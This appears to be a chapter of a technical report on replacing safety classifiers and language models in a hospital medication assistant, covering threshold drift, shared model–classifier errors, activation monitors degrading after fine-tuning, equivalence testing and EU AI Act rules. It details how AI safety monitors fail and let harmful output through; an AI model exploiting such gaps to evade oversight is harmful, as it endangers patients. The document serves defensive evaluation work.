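Suppose the hospital blocks advice that scores above 0.8, and the old classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful outputs. A new classifier ranks outputs in the same order, but its scores are 0.1 lower. Fifteen harmful outputs that used to score between 0.8 and 0.9 now score between 0.7 and 0.8, so the system lets them through.

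| Classifier and threshold | Harmful outputs caught, of 100 | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms per 1,000 harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.8 | 95 | 5 | 10 |
| New, 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| New, 0.7 | 95 | 5 | 10 |

Misses have quadrupled, but pharmacists would mostly notice fewer false alarms and might think the new classifier was better. AUROC, which researchers often use to rate classifiers, would not reveal the problem either. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The new classifier scores every output 0.1 lower, which leaves the order of the outputs unchanged, so both classifiers have the same AUROC.

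In this example, a threshold of 0.7 restores every old decision. With real classifiers, a new threshold will usually match either the old miss rate or the old false-alarm rate, but not both. The adjustment can also be much larger. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compared small models that decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. Two of them had false-alarm rates of about 3.5%, one with a threshold of 0.60 and the other with 0.24.

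An operator can set a new threshold by scoring outputs known to be harmless and choosing the point that blocks an acceptable share of them. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recommends doing this for every release of a security classifier, and converting the scores so that a given number always stands for the same false-alarm rate. Other software can then keep its thresholds when the classifier changes. Berlin also gives a rule for how many harmless examples this takes:

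*n* ≈ 4 ÷ (*r*² × *p*)

Here *p* is the target false-alarm rate and *r* is the acceptable relative error. To set a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value, the hospital would need about 6,400 harmless outputs, which is less than a day's orders. A 0.1% rate would take 64,000, or about a week's orders. Staff would first have to remove the harmful outputs. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, harmful outputs would be about as common as false alarms at the 0.1% rate.

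This method needs no harmful examples, which are scarce, but it therefore does not measure how many the classifier misses. As Berlin points out, a classifier that detects very little can still have a well-calibrated false-alarm rate. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI systems that coordinate clinical work, has a procedure that covers both misses and false alarms. The classifier first runs in "shadow mode", in which the system records its verdicts but does not act on them. Clinicians who did not design the system then judge a sample of cases, with extra cases from near the threshold. The person responsible chooses a threshold based on the results and records the reasons.

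The right threshold also depends on the kind of text the classifier reads. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested detectors with thresholds that gave 5% false alarms in one subject area, and reports a median false-alarm rate of 7% in other areas but 26–31% in the bad cases. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. After the researchers changed the request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's.

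### Scores that change under the same name

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores text and images for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, and returns a yes-or-no flag for each category. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and warns that "custom policies that rely on category_scores may need recalibration over time". Using only the flags is convenient because OpenAI sets the thresholds, but OpenAI doesn't know how a particular hospital weighs a missed danger against a false alarm.

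When OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, it promised that scores would be much more consistent across future versions (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). Users have probably had little chance to check that promise, because OpenAI's developer information still described the September 2024 model in June 2026.

Scores from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, have changed enough to reclassify many texts. The API estimates how likely a comment is to seem rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 100,000 text prompts that other researchers had scored with Perspective by 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts above the usual threshold of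 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

This resembles the hospital example, but the lower scores were partly an improvement. A sentence explaining that Semen Padang is an Indonesian football club scored 0.87 in the old version and 0.01 in the new one. Fewer flags can mean fewer false alarms, more misses or both, and someone has to read the affected cases to tell which.

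The change also made published comparisons between language models out of date. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models partly by how much of their text Perspective scored as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text in April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark's launch. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same and its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Researchers who compared new scores with old published ones could have credited a model or a safety technique with an improvement that came from the change in the classifier.

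Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the scores have changed. If the hospital's classifier runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital's daily test cases should cover the classifier as well as the model.

### The end of Perspective API

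Perspective's users now have to replace it altogether. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access in February. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and mentions only that various tools inspired by Perspective are available. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that use or study the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

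The suggested replacements differ considerably. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, advise users to move to general language models through its own AI plugin, so the verdicts would depend partly on each forum's instructions. *Perspective API shutting down in 2026*, a page by the moderation-tool vendor Vettly, advertises a "drop-in replacement with the same toxicity categories" that uses OpenAI's classifier.

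OpenAI's classifier is not equivalent to Jigsaw's. OpenAI's categories do not include toxicity, so someone has to decide which of them should stand in for it. A rude comment aimed at nobody might count as toxic under Jigsaw's definition but not as harassment under OpenAI's, which requires a target. The scores also mean different things. OpenAI says its scores represent the probability that content violates its policy, while Jigsaw, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, adjusted its scores using an artificial dataset in which half the comments were toxic. A threshold of 0.8 on one service therefore has no particular relation to 0.8 on the other.

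After the shutdown, nobody will be able to run Perspective alongside its successor. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will allow some comparison later. A website whose comments differ from these texts would do better to score a sample of its own comments with Perspective before the end of December and keep the results.

### Category names and written policies

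Two classifiers can both have a "self-harm" category but follow different written policies. OpenAI alone has three self-harm categories: one for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, one for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and one for instructions and encouragement. If a hospital's old classifier flagged any mention of self-harm and the new one flags only encouragement, a patient's disclosure would no longer reach staff. Both classifiers could still score well on tests of their own policies.

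Even the written policy may not match what the classifier learned. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its instructions for labelling the training data let annotators apply the label if either was true. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes three reasons labels disagree: annotators make mistakes about the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. More careful labelling can fix the mistakes, but somebody has to decide what the policy should be to resolve the ambiguity and the differences in values.

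A replacement classifier may also use different labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety classifiers with different sets of labels, some of which included "disputed". For those classifiers, the researchers calculated results twice, counting disputed cases as safe and then as unsafe. A hospital would have to choose one of these rules before installing such a classifier, or its software might let disputed advice through by default.

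Safety classifiers that flag similar shares of responses can still disagree about which ones to flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran three classifiers on the same responses. LlamaGuard flagged 14% of them, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Agreement on individual responses was measured with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. LlamaGuard and WildGuard scored 0.66, and the other two pairs scored 0.47 and 0.48. These figures imply that LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma disagreed on roughly 14% of responses, about as many as LlamaGuard flagged in total.

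*MUSE* (2026) compared WildGuard with a GPT-5.2 model acting as a judge. The two agreed on 98.3% of single exchanges but only 62.1% of longer conversations. When the researchers also counted partial compliance with a harmful request as harmful, agreement on the longer conversations rose to 77.9%, so a difference in definition explained a good part of the gap. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges from different model families gave very similar results for needless refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance, the error a safety classifier is meant to catch.

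The hospital should read the cases where the two classifiers disagree, because disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong, and the new one may well follow a better policy. Classifiers that agree on ordinary text can also differ in how well they withstand deliberate attempts to get past them, so the hospital should test this separately.

### Errors that the model and the classifier share

A classifier protects patients only from the mistakes its own model makes. The rate at which harmful advice gets past both parts is:

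harmful outputs that get through = model's error rate × share of those errors that the classifier misses

Suppose the hospital's model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 outputs and the classifier misses 5% of these errors. At 10,000 orders a day, an average of one dangerous error gets through every two days. If the classifier misses half of this model's errors, five get through each day. The classifier's published miss rate could be 5% in both cases, because the supplier probably measured it on harmful text from other sources.

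A classifier might miss many of a model's errors because developers built both from the same base model. If that base model learned a wrong maximum dose for a drug, the assistant may recommend the dose and the classifier may not flag it. Many classifiers start from well-known language models. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 comes from Llama 3.1, ShieldGemma from Gemma 2 and WildGuard from Mistral 7B. OpenAI built its 2024 moderation model on GPT-4o. A shared base does not prove shared errors, but Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherited values from their base models, which makes the concern plausible. A hospital that runs a Llama model and replaces WildGuard with Llama Guard should check for shared errors even if Llama Guard has better test results.

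Replacing the model can cause the same problem. Suppose a new model makes only half as many dangerous errors, one in 2,000, but they are subtler and the classifier misses half of them. The hospital now lets through 25 harmful outputs in 100,000, five times as many as with the original pair, even though the classifier is unchanged. Tests of the model alone and tests of the classifier on a fixed set of texts would still be valid, but the hospital would no longer have evidence of what share of the model's errors the classifier catches. *ClinGuard* therefore treats a new model as a reason to recalibrate.

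False alarms can also change with the model. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content, so a model that explains its refusals at greater length might get blocked more often. In August 2026, the sample code in OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, used GPT-5.6 with the moderation service. By late November it used GPT-6.2 Astra but still requested the classifier by the same alias. The published evaluations of the September 2024 classifier, in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), "do not cover more recent datasets or models", so they can't show whether the classifier works well on the newer model's text.

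A safety classifier depends most closely on the model it monitors when it reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model calculates as it processes text. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, left such classifiers unchanged while updating the models they monitored. The classifiers' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of tests after quantization, but in 43–54% of tests after fine-tuning. Duan recommends revalidating by default after fine-tuning.

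A stable AUROC does not show that a classifier's threshold still works after the model is replaced. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model in 18 tests. False alarms at least doubled in ten tests, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. At the hospital, that increase would mean about 1,500 blocked orders a day instead of 100. In another test, false alarms fell by more than half, but detection of harmful prompts also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 tests, and none of the classifiers met Duan's criteria for being stale.

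Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine tests, most of which replaced a raw base model with a version trained to follow instructions. Few operators would make that change in a live system. In the other nine, which were mostly closer to ordinary updates, the threshold failed three times. The two groups also differed in prompt format, so the experiment can't show whether the kind of update explains the difference. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which takes few resources, partly fixed the problem in the first group, bringing false alarms back to about 1% in every test.

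### Replacing a classifier with a known gap

There is a good argument for replacing some classifiers quickly. Berlin notes that harmful inputs to security systems change fast while harmless ones stay fairly stable, so teams retrain constantly. If a classifier has a known gap, keeping it during a long review also causes harm. Suppose the hospital finds that its classifier misses overdoses of a newly approved drug and so lets through two harmful pieces of advice each day. During a 60-day review, 120 more would get through.

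Replacing the classifier quickly is also risky, because the new one could close this gap but open another, or block too much. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared two of Anthropic's models and found that they differed on biology questions mainly because one had an added safety classifier. Many of the refusals in the disputed cases were false alarms.

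The hospital can avoid much of the first risk by adding the new classifier before removing the old one. If the system blocks advice when either classifier flags it, harmful advice gets through only when both miss it. As long as the model stays the same, misses can't rise above their old level, however poor the new classifier is. False alarms can rise, but only up to the sum of the two classifiers' false alarms. If the old one raises 100 a day and the new one 150, pharmacists would have at most 250 to check. If they can handle the extra work, the hospital could add the new classifier as an emergency change after a short test and save the longer review for the decision to switch off the old one.

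Makers of malware detectors have used a similar arrangement for false alarms. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) proposes correcting a detector at the customer's site, because an update for all customers can take weeks or months. The customer moves to the new general version only once it correctly handles every false alarm the customer has reported. The hospital could likewise keep its old classifier running until the new one catches every piece of dangerous advice that the old one is known to have caught.

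## How much evidence shows that two components are equivalent

Suppose the hospital runs its old and new language models on 200 past orders, and a pharmacist marks the answers. Only the old model is right on seven orders, and only the new one is right on three. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The supplier therefore correctly reports "no significant difference", but this doesn't show that the models are equivalent. The 90% confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well, runs from the new model being 0.6 percentage points more accurate to 4.6 points less accurate. If it were 4.6 points less accurate, it would make 460 more mistakes a day on 10,000 daily orders.

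A supplier that tests less is more likely to find no significant difference. A test of 20 orders would almost never show one. With a million orders, a difference of 0.05 points could well be significant, although it amounts to only five orders a day. The hospital can't use a significance test of this kind to decide whether a difference is small enough to accept.

### The tolerated margin

In an equivalence test, the hospital sets a margin, the largest difference it will tolerate, and assumes that the new model is worse by at least that much until the results show otherwise. A test that is too small therefore counts against the new model, rather than in its favour as it would if the hospital started by assuming no difference. None of the published claims about compressed models that Singh examined was supported by an equivalence test.

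The margin should be based on the harm that extra mistakes would do. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) shows how engineers can work this out for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Pilots already look out for these signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, and the safety assessment allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide that allowance among the possible causes, giving the image-recognition component a failure limit of 2 in 10,000 per flight. Pai uses this limit to derive how often the component may miss a sign in a single image.

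The hospital could reason the same way. Suppose it will accept at most ten more wrong pieces of advice a day reaching patients, and pharmacists catch 80% of the assistant's mistakes. The new model can then make up to 50 more mistakes a day than the old one, a margin of 0.5 points. But the 80% comes from experience with the old model, and pharmacists may catch a smaller share of the new model's mistakes until they learn its weaknesses.

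### Non-inferiority and the two one-sided tests

A non-inferiority test checks only that the new part is not worse than the old one by the margin or more. That is enough for a model's accuracy, since nobody would reject a model for being too accurate. For other properties, a change in either direction can cause trouble. If a new classifier blocks far more advice than the old one, pharmacists may not cope, and if it blocks far less, it may be missing dangerous advice. An equivalence test covers both directions, usually through a procedure called two one-sided tests:

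1. Fix the measure, the margin δ and the number of cases *n* before anyone sees the results.
2. Run both parts on the same cases. Count the negative flips, *b*, and the cases that only the new part gets right, *c*.
3. Calculate the difference, *d* = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, and its standard error, *s* = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*. The standard error measures how much *d* would vary from one sample of cases to another.
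4. To rule out that the new part is worse by the margin, check that (δ − *d*) ÷ *s* is greater than 1.645.
5. To rule out that it is better by the margin, check that (δ + *d*) ÷ *s* is greater than 1.645.
6. Call the parts equivalent only if both checks succeed.

Using 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly passing each check at about 5%. Passing both checks means that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. Step 4 alone is the non-inferiority test.

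Suppose the hospital tests 12,400 orders with a margin of 0.5 points and finds 318 negative flips and 302 corrections. The new model is 0.13 points worse, with a standard error of 0.20 points. The checks give 1.85 and 3.13, so the models are equivalent within the margin. The 200-order test fails step 4 because its measured difference of 2 points is outside the margin. That doesn't prove the new model is worse, but the hospital could run a larger test to find out whether it is.

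### How many cases a comparison takes

If the two models are in fact equally accurate, a non-inferiority test needs roughly this many cases:

*n* ≈ 6.18 × (share of cases on which the two differ in correctness) ÷ margin²

The multiplier 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of accepting a model that is worse by exactly the margin, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that an equally good model passes (80% power). If one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of orders, and the margin is 0.5 percentage points, the hospital needs 6.18 × 0.05 ÷ 0.005², or about 12,400 orders. Also testing that the new model isn't better by more than the margin, with the same power, raises the multiplier to 8.56 and the total to about 17,100.

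| Cases that differ in correctness | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 4,900 | 124,000 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 12,400 | 309,000 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 24,700 | 618,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. An update with few flips takes less testing, which gives suppliers another reason to train for few flips. The formula gives too few cases if the new model is slightly worse than the old one. If its true accuracy is 0.25 points lower, which is still inside the margin, the hospital needs nearly 50,000 orders to give it the same chance of passing.

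The hospital receives 12,400 orders in little more than a day, but pharmacists have to judge which recommendations were right. They can skip the orders on which both models recommend the same thing, because the models are then both right or both wrong, which doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. If the recommendations differ on 8% of orders, pharmacists have to judge about 1,000, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each.

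A model can still perform much worse on one kind of order when its average is acceptable, so each critical characteristic needs its own margin and test. With ten independent tests at 80% power, a model that was equivalent in every respect would pass all ten only 11% of the time. To raise that to about 80%, each test would need 98% power and 2.2 times as many cases. A hospital that lists 50 characteristics and tests each one on few cases will therefore reject good models or, more likely, start making exceptions.

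### Rare and severe failures

A margin of 0.5 points would be absurd for fatal overdoses, since it would allow 50 more of them a day. For failures like this, the hospital needs an upper limit on how often they happen at all. If a model fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three:

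95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, after *n* tests without a failure

The hospital needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 orders. If one failure turns up, it needs about 47,000 tests in total for the same claim. This time pharmacists can't skip the orders on which the models agree, because both could be recommending the same overdose. Reading 30,000 answers at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. An automatic checker would be faster, but if it detects only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests with no detected failures doubles from 3 ÷ *n* to 6 ÷ *n*.

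All of this assumes that the test inputs resemble those in actual use. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of the inputs it gets wrong, so the rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the model. Suppose the medication assistant gives a dangerous dose for one in 500 children's orders and never for adults' orders. If children account for 1% of orders, it fails on one order in 50,000. If the hospital opens a children's ward and their share rises to 20%, the same model fails on one order in 2,500.

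The tests must also be independent. Running the same 3,000 prescriptions ten times produces 30,000 orders but little more evidence than running them once. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between test failures can make a run without failures look far too reassuring.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes tests that deliberately include a larger share of the kinds of cases most likely to cause failures than ordinary use does. If the system's failure rate on each kind of case stays the same, its overall failure rate in ordinary use should be no higher than in these tests. But the tester has to know which cases are hard. A retrained model can have different weaknesses from the old one, so adding kidney patients because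 the old model struggled with them might make the test easier for the new model.

### Failure rates too low to test

Testing of this kind is impractical for systems with the strictest reliability requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

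They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from how fast the failure rate falls. For one experimental program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to run several separately written programs and let them vote, on the assumption that they rarely fail together. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

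The hospital would make the same mistake if it tested its model and safety classifier separately and multiplied their failure rates. Butler and Finelli give an example with programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Someone who then assumed the programs fail independently would calculate about 3 joint failures per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

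The medication assistant can be tested faster than flight controls, because computers can process old orders much faster than doctors write new ones. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for systems that receive inputs rarely, but point out that checking the answers often takes longer than producing them. Checking is what limits the hospital's testing, since showing that a failure happens less than once in a million orders would require three million checked answers, which would take one pharmacist more than 50 years of working time.

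### What the old part's record is worth

People often argue that a new system needs less testing because the old one worked well for years and the new one, as an improvement, must be at least as safe. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how strong a claim this argument supports. An assessor states how reliable the old system was and how confident they are that the new one is no worse. The method gives the worst expected failure rate for the new system under any set of beliefs that fits these statements. It requires that the job and operating conditions stay the same, and that the tests be independent and resemble use.

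In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11%, because the assessor has not ruled out that the new system, if worse, fails every time. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate falls to about one in 1,000. Further tests barely lower it, because the assessor never claimed that the old system failed less often than that.

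The record can do more if the assessor describes the old system in detail, giving a probability for every possible failure rate. In an example where these rates average about one in 1,000, Littlewood and colleagues compare their method with testing the new system alone:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Failure rate claimed | Failure-free tests, using the old record | Failure-free tests, ignoring it |
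|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 8,800 | 100,000 | 40,394 |
| 100% | 1 in 38,000 | 100,000 | about 175,000 |

Using the old record cut testing by nearly half only when the assessor was certain of the improvement. When the assessor was 90% confident, this cautious method required more than twice as many tests as ignoring the record would have. The comparison is loose because the method gives an expected failure rate while the tests alone give a 99% confidence limit, and the inputs are only illustrative.

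Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as safe as the old one should not take their belief about the old system as the starting belief about the new one and update it with test results. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is too optimistic. Failure-free tests quickly rule out a terrible system but take much longer to rule out a mediocre one. If the old system might have been terrible, the new one might have improved only to mediocre, and it could pass many tests while still being unsafe.

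A longer record for the old system can also increase the amount of testing the new one needs. In calculations with a target of one failure in 100 million runs, Salako and colleagues found that the old system's record helped most at around 500 million failure-free runs. Beyond that, the new system needed more and more testing because the assessor had allowed a small chance that it was worse than the old one, and the closer to perfect the old system looks, the more likely the new one is to fall short of it. The international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, avoids such calculations by accepting a past record only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict because small changes rarely ruin reliability.

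For AI models, the hard part is justifying confidence that an update is no worse than the version it replaces. A hospital relying on its record of earlier updates would need about 300 without a bad one to claim, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% are bad. At one update a quarter, that would take 75 years. A supplier with thousands of internal training runs might do better if it kept the results. A new version could also do well on its own tests and still make the whole system worse. Littlewood and colleagues warn of this for any component whose specification misdescribes what the system needs from it.

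### How medicine makers compare old and new products

Makers of biological medicines, which are mostly proteins produced in living cells, have a similar problem when they change their manufacturing process, because they can't assume that the product will stay the same. The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in their Manufacturing Process* (2005), the European edition of the international guideline ICH Q5E, allows differences between the old and new products if the two are "highly similar" and existing knowledge is good enough to predict that any differences will not harm safety or efficacy.

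The manufacturer first works out what the change could plausibly do to the product and sets criteria for similarity. It then compares the structure, biological activity, purity and other properties of the old and new products in the laboratory. No clinical study is necessary if the products are highly similar and the tests are sensitive enough to detect differences that matter, or if the manufacturer finds a difference but can justify, from experience and data, that it is harmless. If the tests are not sensitive enough, the manufacturer should consider better tests, or studies in animals or patients. If it finds a difference that might do harm, it should consider those studies, because more laboratory data will probably not settle the question.

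Much of this also applies to retrained models. Under the guideline, routine batch tests are generally not sufficient evidence after a process change, because they are meant to confirm ordinary quality. A supplier's standard benchmark has the same weakness. Manufacturers should add tests for the likely effects of each change. If a supplier began rewarding brevity, for example, a tester would look for missing warnings. Manufacturers may also need to measure one property by several methods that work on different principles, because one method may miss a difference that another detects. They should also watch for drift over a series of changes. A model that loses 0.4 points in each of five updates passes a 0.5-point margin every time but ends up 2 points worse, so the hospital should compare each new version with both the original baseline and the previous version.

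The analogy is weaker on what laboratory tests can establish. The guideline applies to proteins that manufacturers can purify and characterise to a high degree, and whose measured properties often help predict their effects on patients. No measurement of a language model's weights predicts its advice in this way, so a reviewer can seldom rely on the equivalent of laboratory tests alone. Gene and cell therapies may be a closer comparison. ICH has proposed a separate annex for them, which NSF, a standards and consulting organisation, attributes to the unique challenges of developing and regulating them.

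In another respect, the hospital is better off than a medicine maker, because it can give both models the same order as often as it likes without risk to anyone. A patient can't take the old and new medicines at the same time and show the separate effect of each. A clinical trial with 12,400 paired cases would be enormous, but the hospital can compare the models on that many cases using one day's orders and two weeks of a pharmacist's time.

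### Regression suites, parallel running and staged release

The hospital can collect its evidence in three settings, which reveal different faults.

| Method | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite: a fixed set of past cases with known answers | The return of known faults, and broken formats | New kinds of fault, and changes in the mix of patients |
| Parallel running without effect: the new part handles live cases, but nobody acts on its output | Differences on current cases, including fairly rare ones | Effects that arise only when people or software use the output |
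| Staged release: the new part serves a small share of real cases, then more | Staff reactions, and trouble with other software or stored records | Rare failures, and harm that nobody notices |

A regression suite takes minutes to run, so the hospital can use it on every update and in the daily checks for unannounced changes. But the hospital can't use it to estimate a failure rate, because past failures are not a representative sample of future orders. The suite also becomes less useful if the supplier trains on its cases, because the new model may then pass only because it has learned those answers.

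Parallel running provides the representative orders that the calculations in this section require. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 300,000 orders, or 30 days of parallel running, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one order in 100,000. Somebody still has to recognise the fault when it appears, and pharmacists who read only the orders where the models disagree will miss any mistake that both make.

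During a parallel run, nobody acts on the new model's advice, so it can't influence the pharmacists, the order form or what the next model reads in the patient's record. Only use can test those effects, so staged release is necessary even after a good parallel run. But staged release is poor at finding rare failures. If the new model handles 5% of orders, or 500 a day, a week without a dangerous error shows only that such errors occur less than about once in 1,200 orders. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 could take two months to appear, and it would then affect a real patient.

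## Which changes need new approval, and which can be approved in advance

A hospital that has good evidence for a replacement may still need approval before using it. Few regulators have a direct test of whether a new part is equivalent to the old one. Approval requirements mostly depend on whether the change could affect safety or alter the system's purpose, and whether the supplier planned for it in the original approval.

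### The EU test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Before such a system goes into use, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements for areas such as accuracy, robustness, data and human oversight. If the hospital were in the EU, its medication assistant would probably be high-risk, because the Act's definition includes products that need third-party assessment under EU safety laws, as many medical devices do.

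Some later changes oblige the provider to repeat the assessment. Article 3(23) calls such a change a substantial modification, and its test has this structure:

substantial modification = not planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system, even if the system stays with its current user.

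It is hard to know whether a new model affects compliance before testing it. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, sets a lower threshold than the definition. It recommends a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A supplier that followed the recital would start a new assessment as soon as it replaced the language model, while one that followed only the definition could test the new model first and forgo the assessment if it concluded that the model still complied. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but do not override its articles.

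Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the idea of treating a modified product as new comes from older EU product law. Under the Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law, a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, and if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. That saves a lot of work when someone replaces a motor, but probably less when someone retrains a language model, because it is hard to tell which parts of the model's behaviour have stayed the same.

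The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products under EU safety laws. The second date would apply to the medication assistant. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The regulation also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text does not yet include the amendments.

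Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the Act's rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing an AI component could therefore bring an older system under the Act.

The Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, while these were still in preparation, Schnurr proposed that they include criteria for judging a change's effects on compliance, a typology of technical changes, and lists of examples that do and do not count as substantial modifications. He wrote for CERRE, a research centre that received support or input on the project from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are his own.

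### Applying the test to the three AI parts

Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. He leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, because that depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. The medication assistant is a harder case if its new language model is as accurate as the old one but makes different mistakes. Accuracy would then be no reason for a new assessment, but the Act also requires risk management, and the supplier may have designed its precautions around the old model's weaknesses. It is safer to treat an unplanned change of model as substantial until the supplier has evidence that it isn't.

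Schnurr lists "post-training on new human feedback" among the changes that may alter a system's risks, and introducing a new reward model often involves such training. Suppose the medication assistant's supplier described its quarterly retraining in the initial assessment but mentioned only the data. If the supplier later starts rewarding brevity, it will have planned the retraining but not the new reward. The initial assessment should therefore describe the rewards as well.

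Article 43 also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them and documented them. Such changes do not count as substantial. The recital refers to systems "automatically adapting" how they work, which does not describe a supplier's quarterly in-house retraining well. The supplier may not need the exemption, though, because the general definition of a substantial change already excludes any change planned in the initial assessment.

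For safety classifiers, Schnurr's list of risky changes includes replaced guardrails, reconfigured filters and new safety thresholds. He also discusses a customer who lowers a threshold on the vendor's settings page, which can change the system's risks without new code or training. So if the hospital lowered its blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, that might legally count as modifying the system.

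The amended Act defines a safety function partly by what the provider intends. Software has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is solely for user assistance or convenience. The hospital's classifier clearly meets this definition. A company that sold the same classifier as a writing aid could argue that it has no safety function, so a component's legal status can depend on the purpose its supplier states as well as on what it does.

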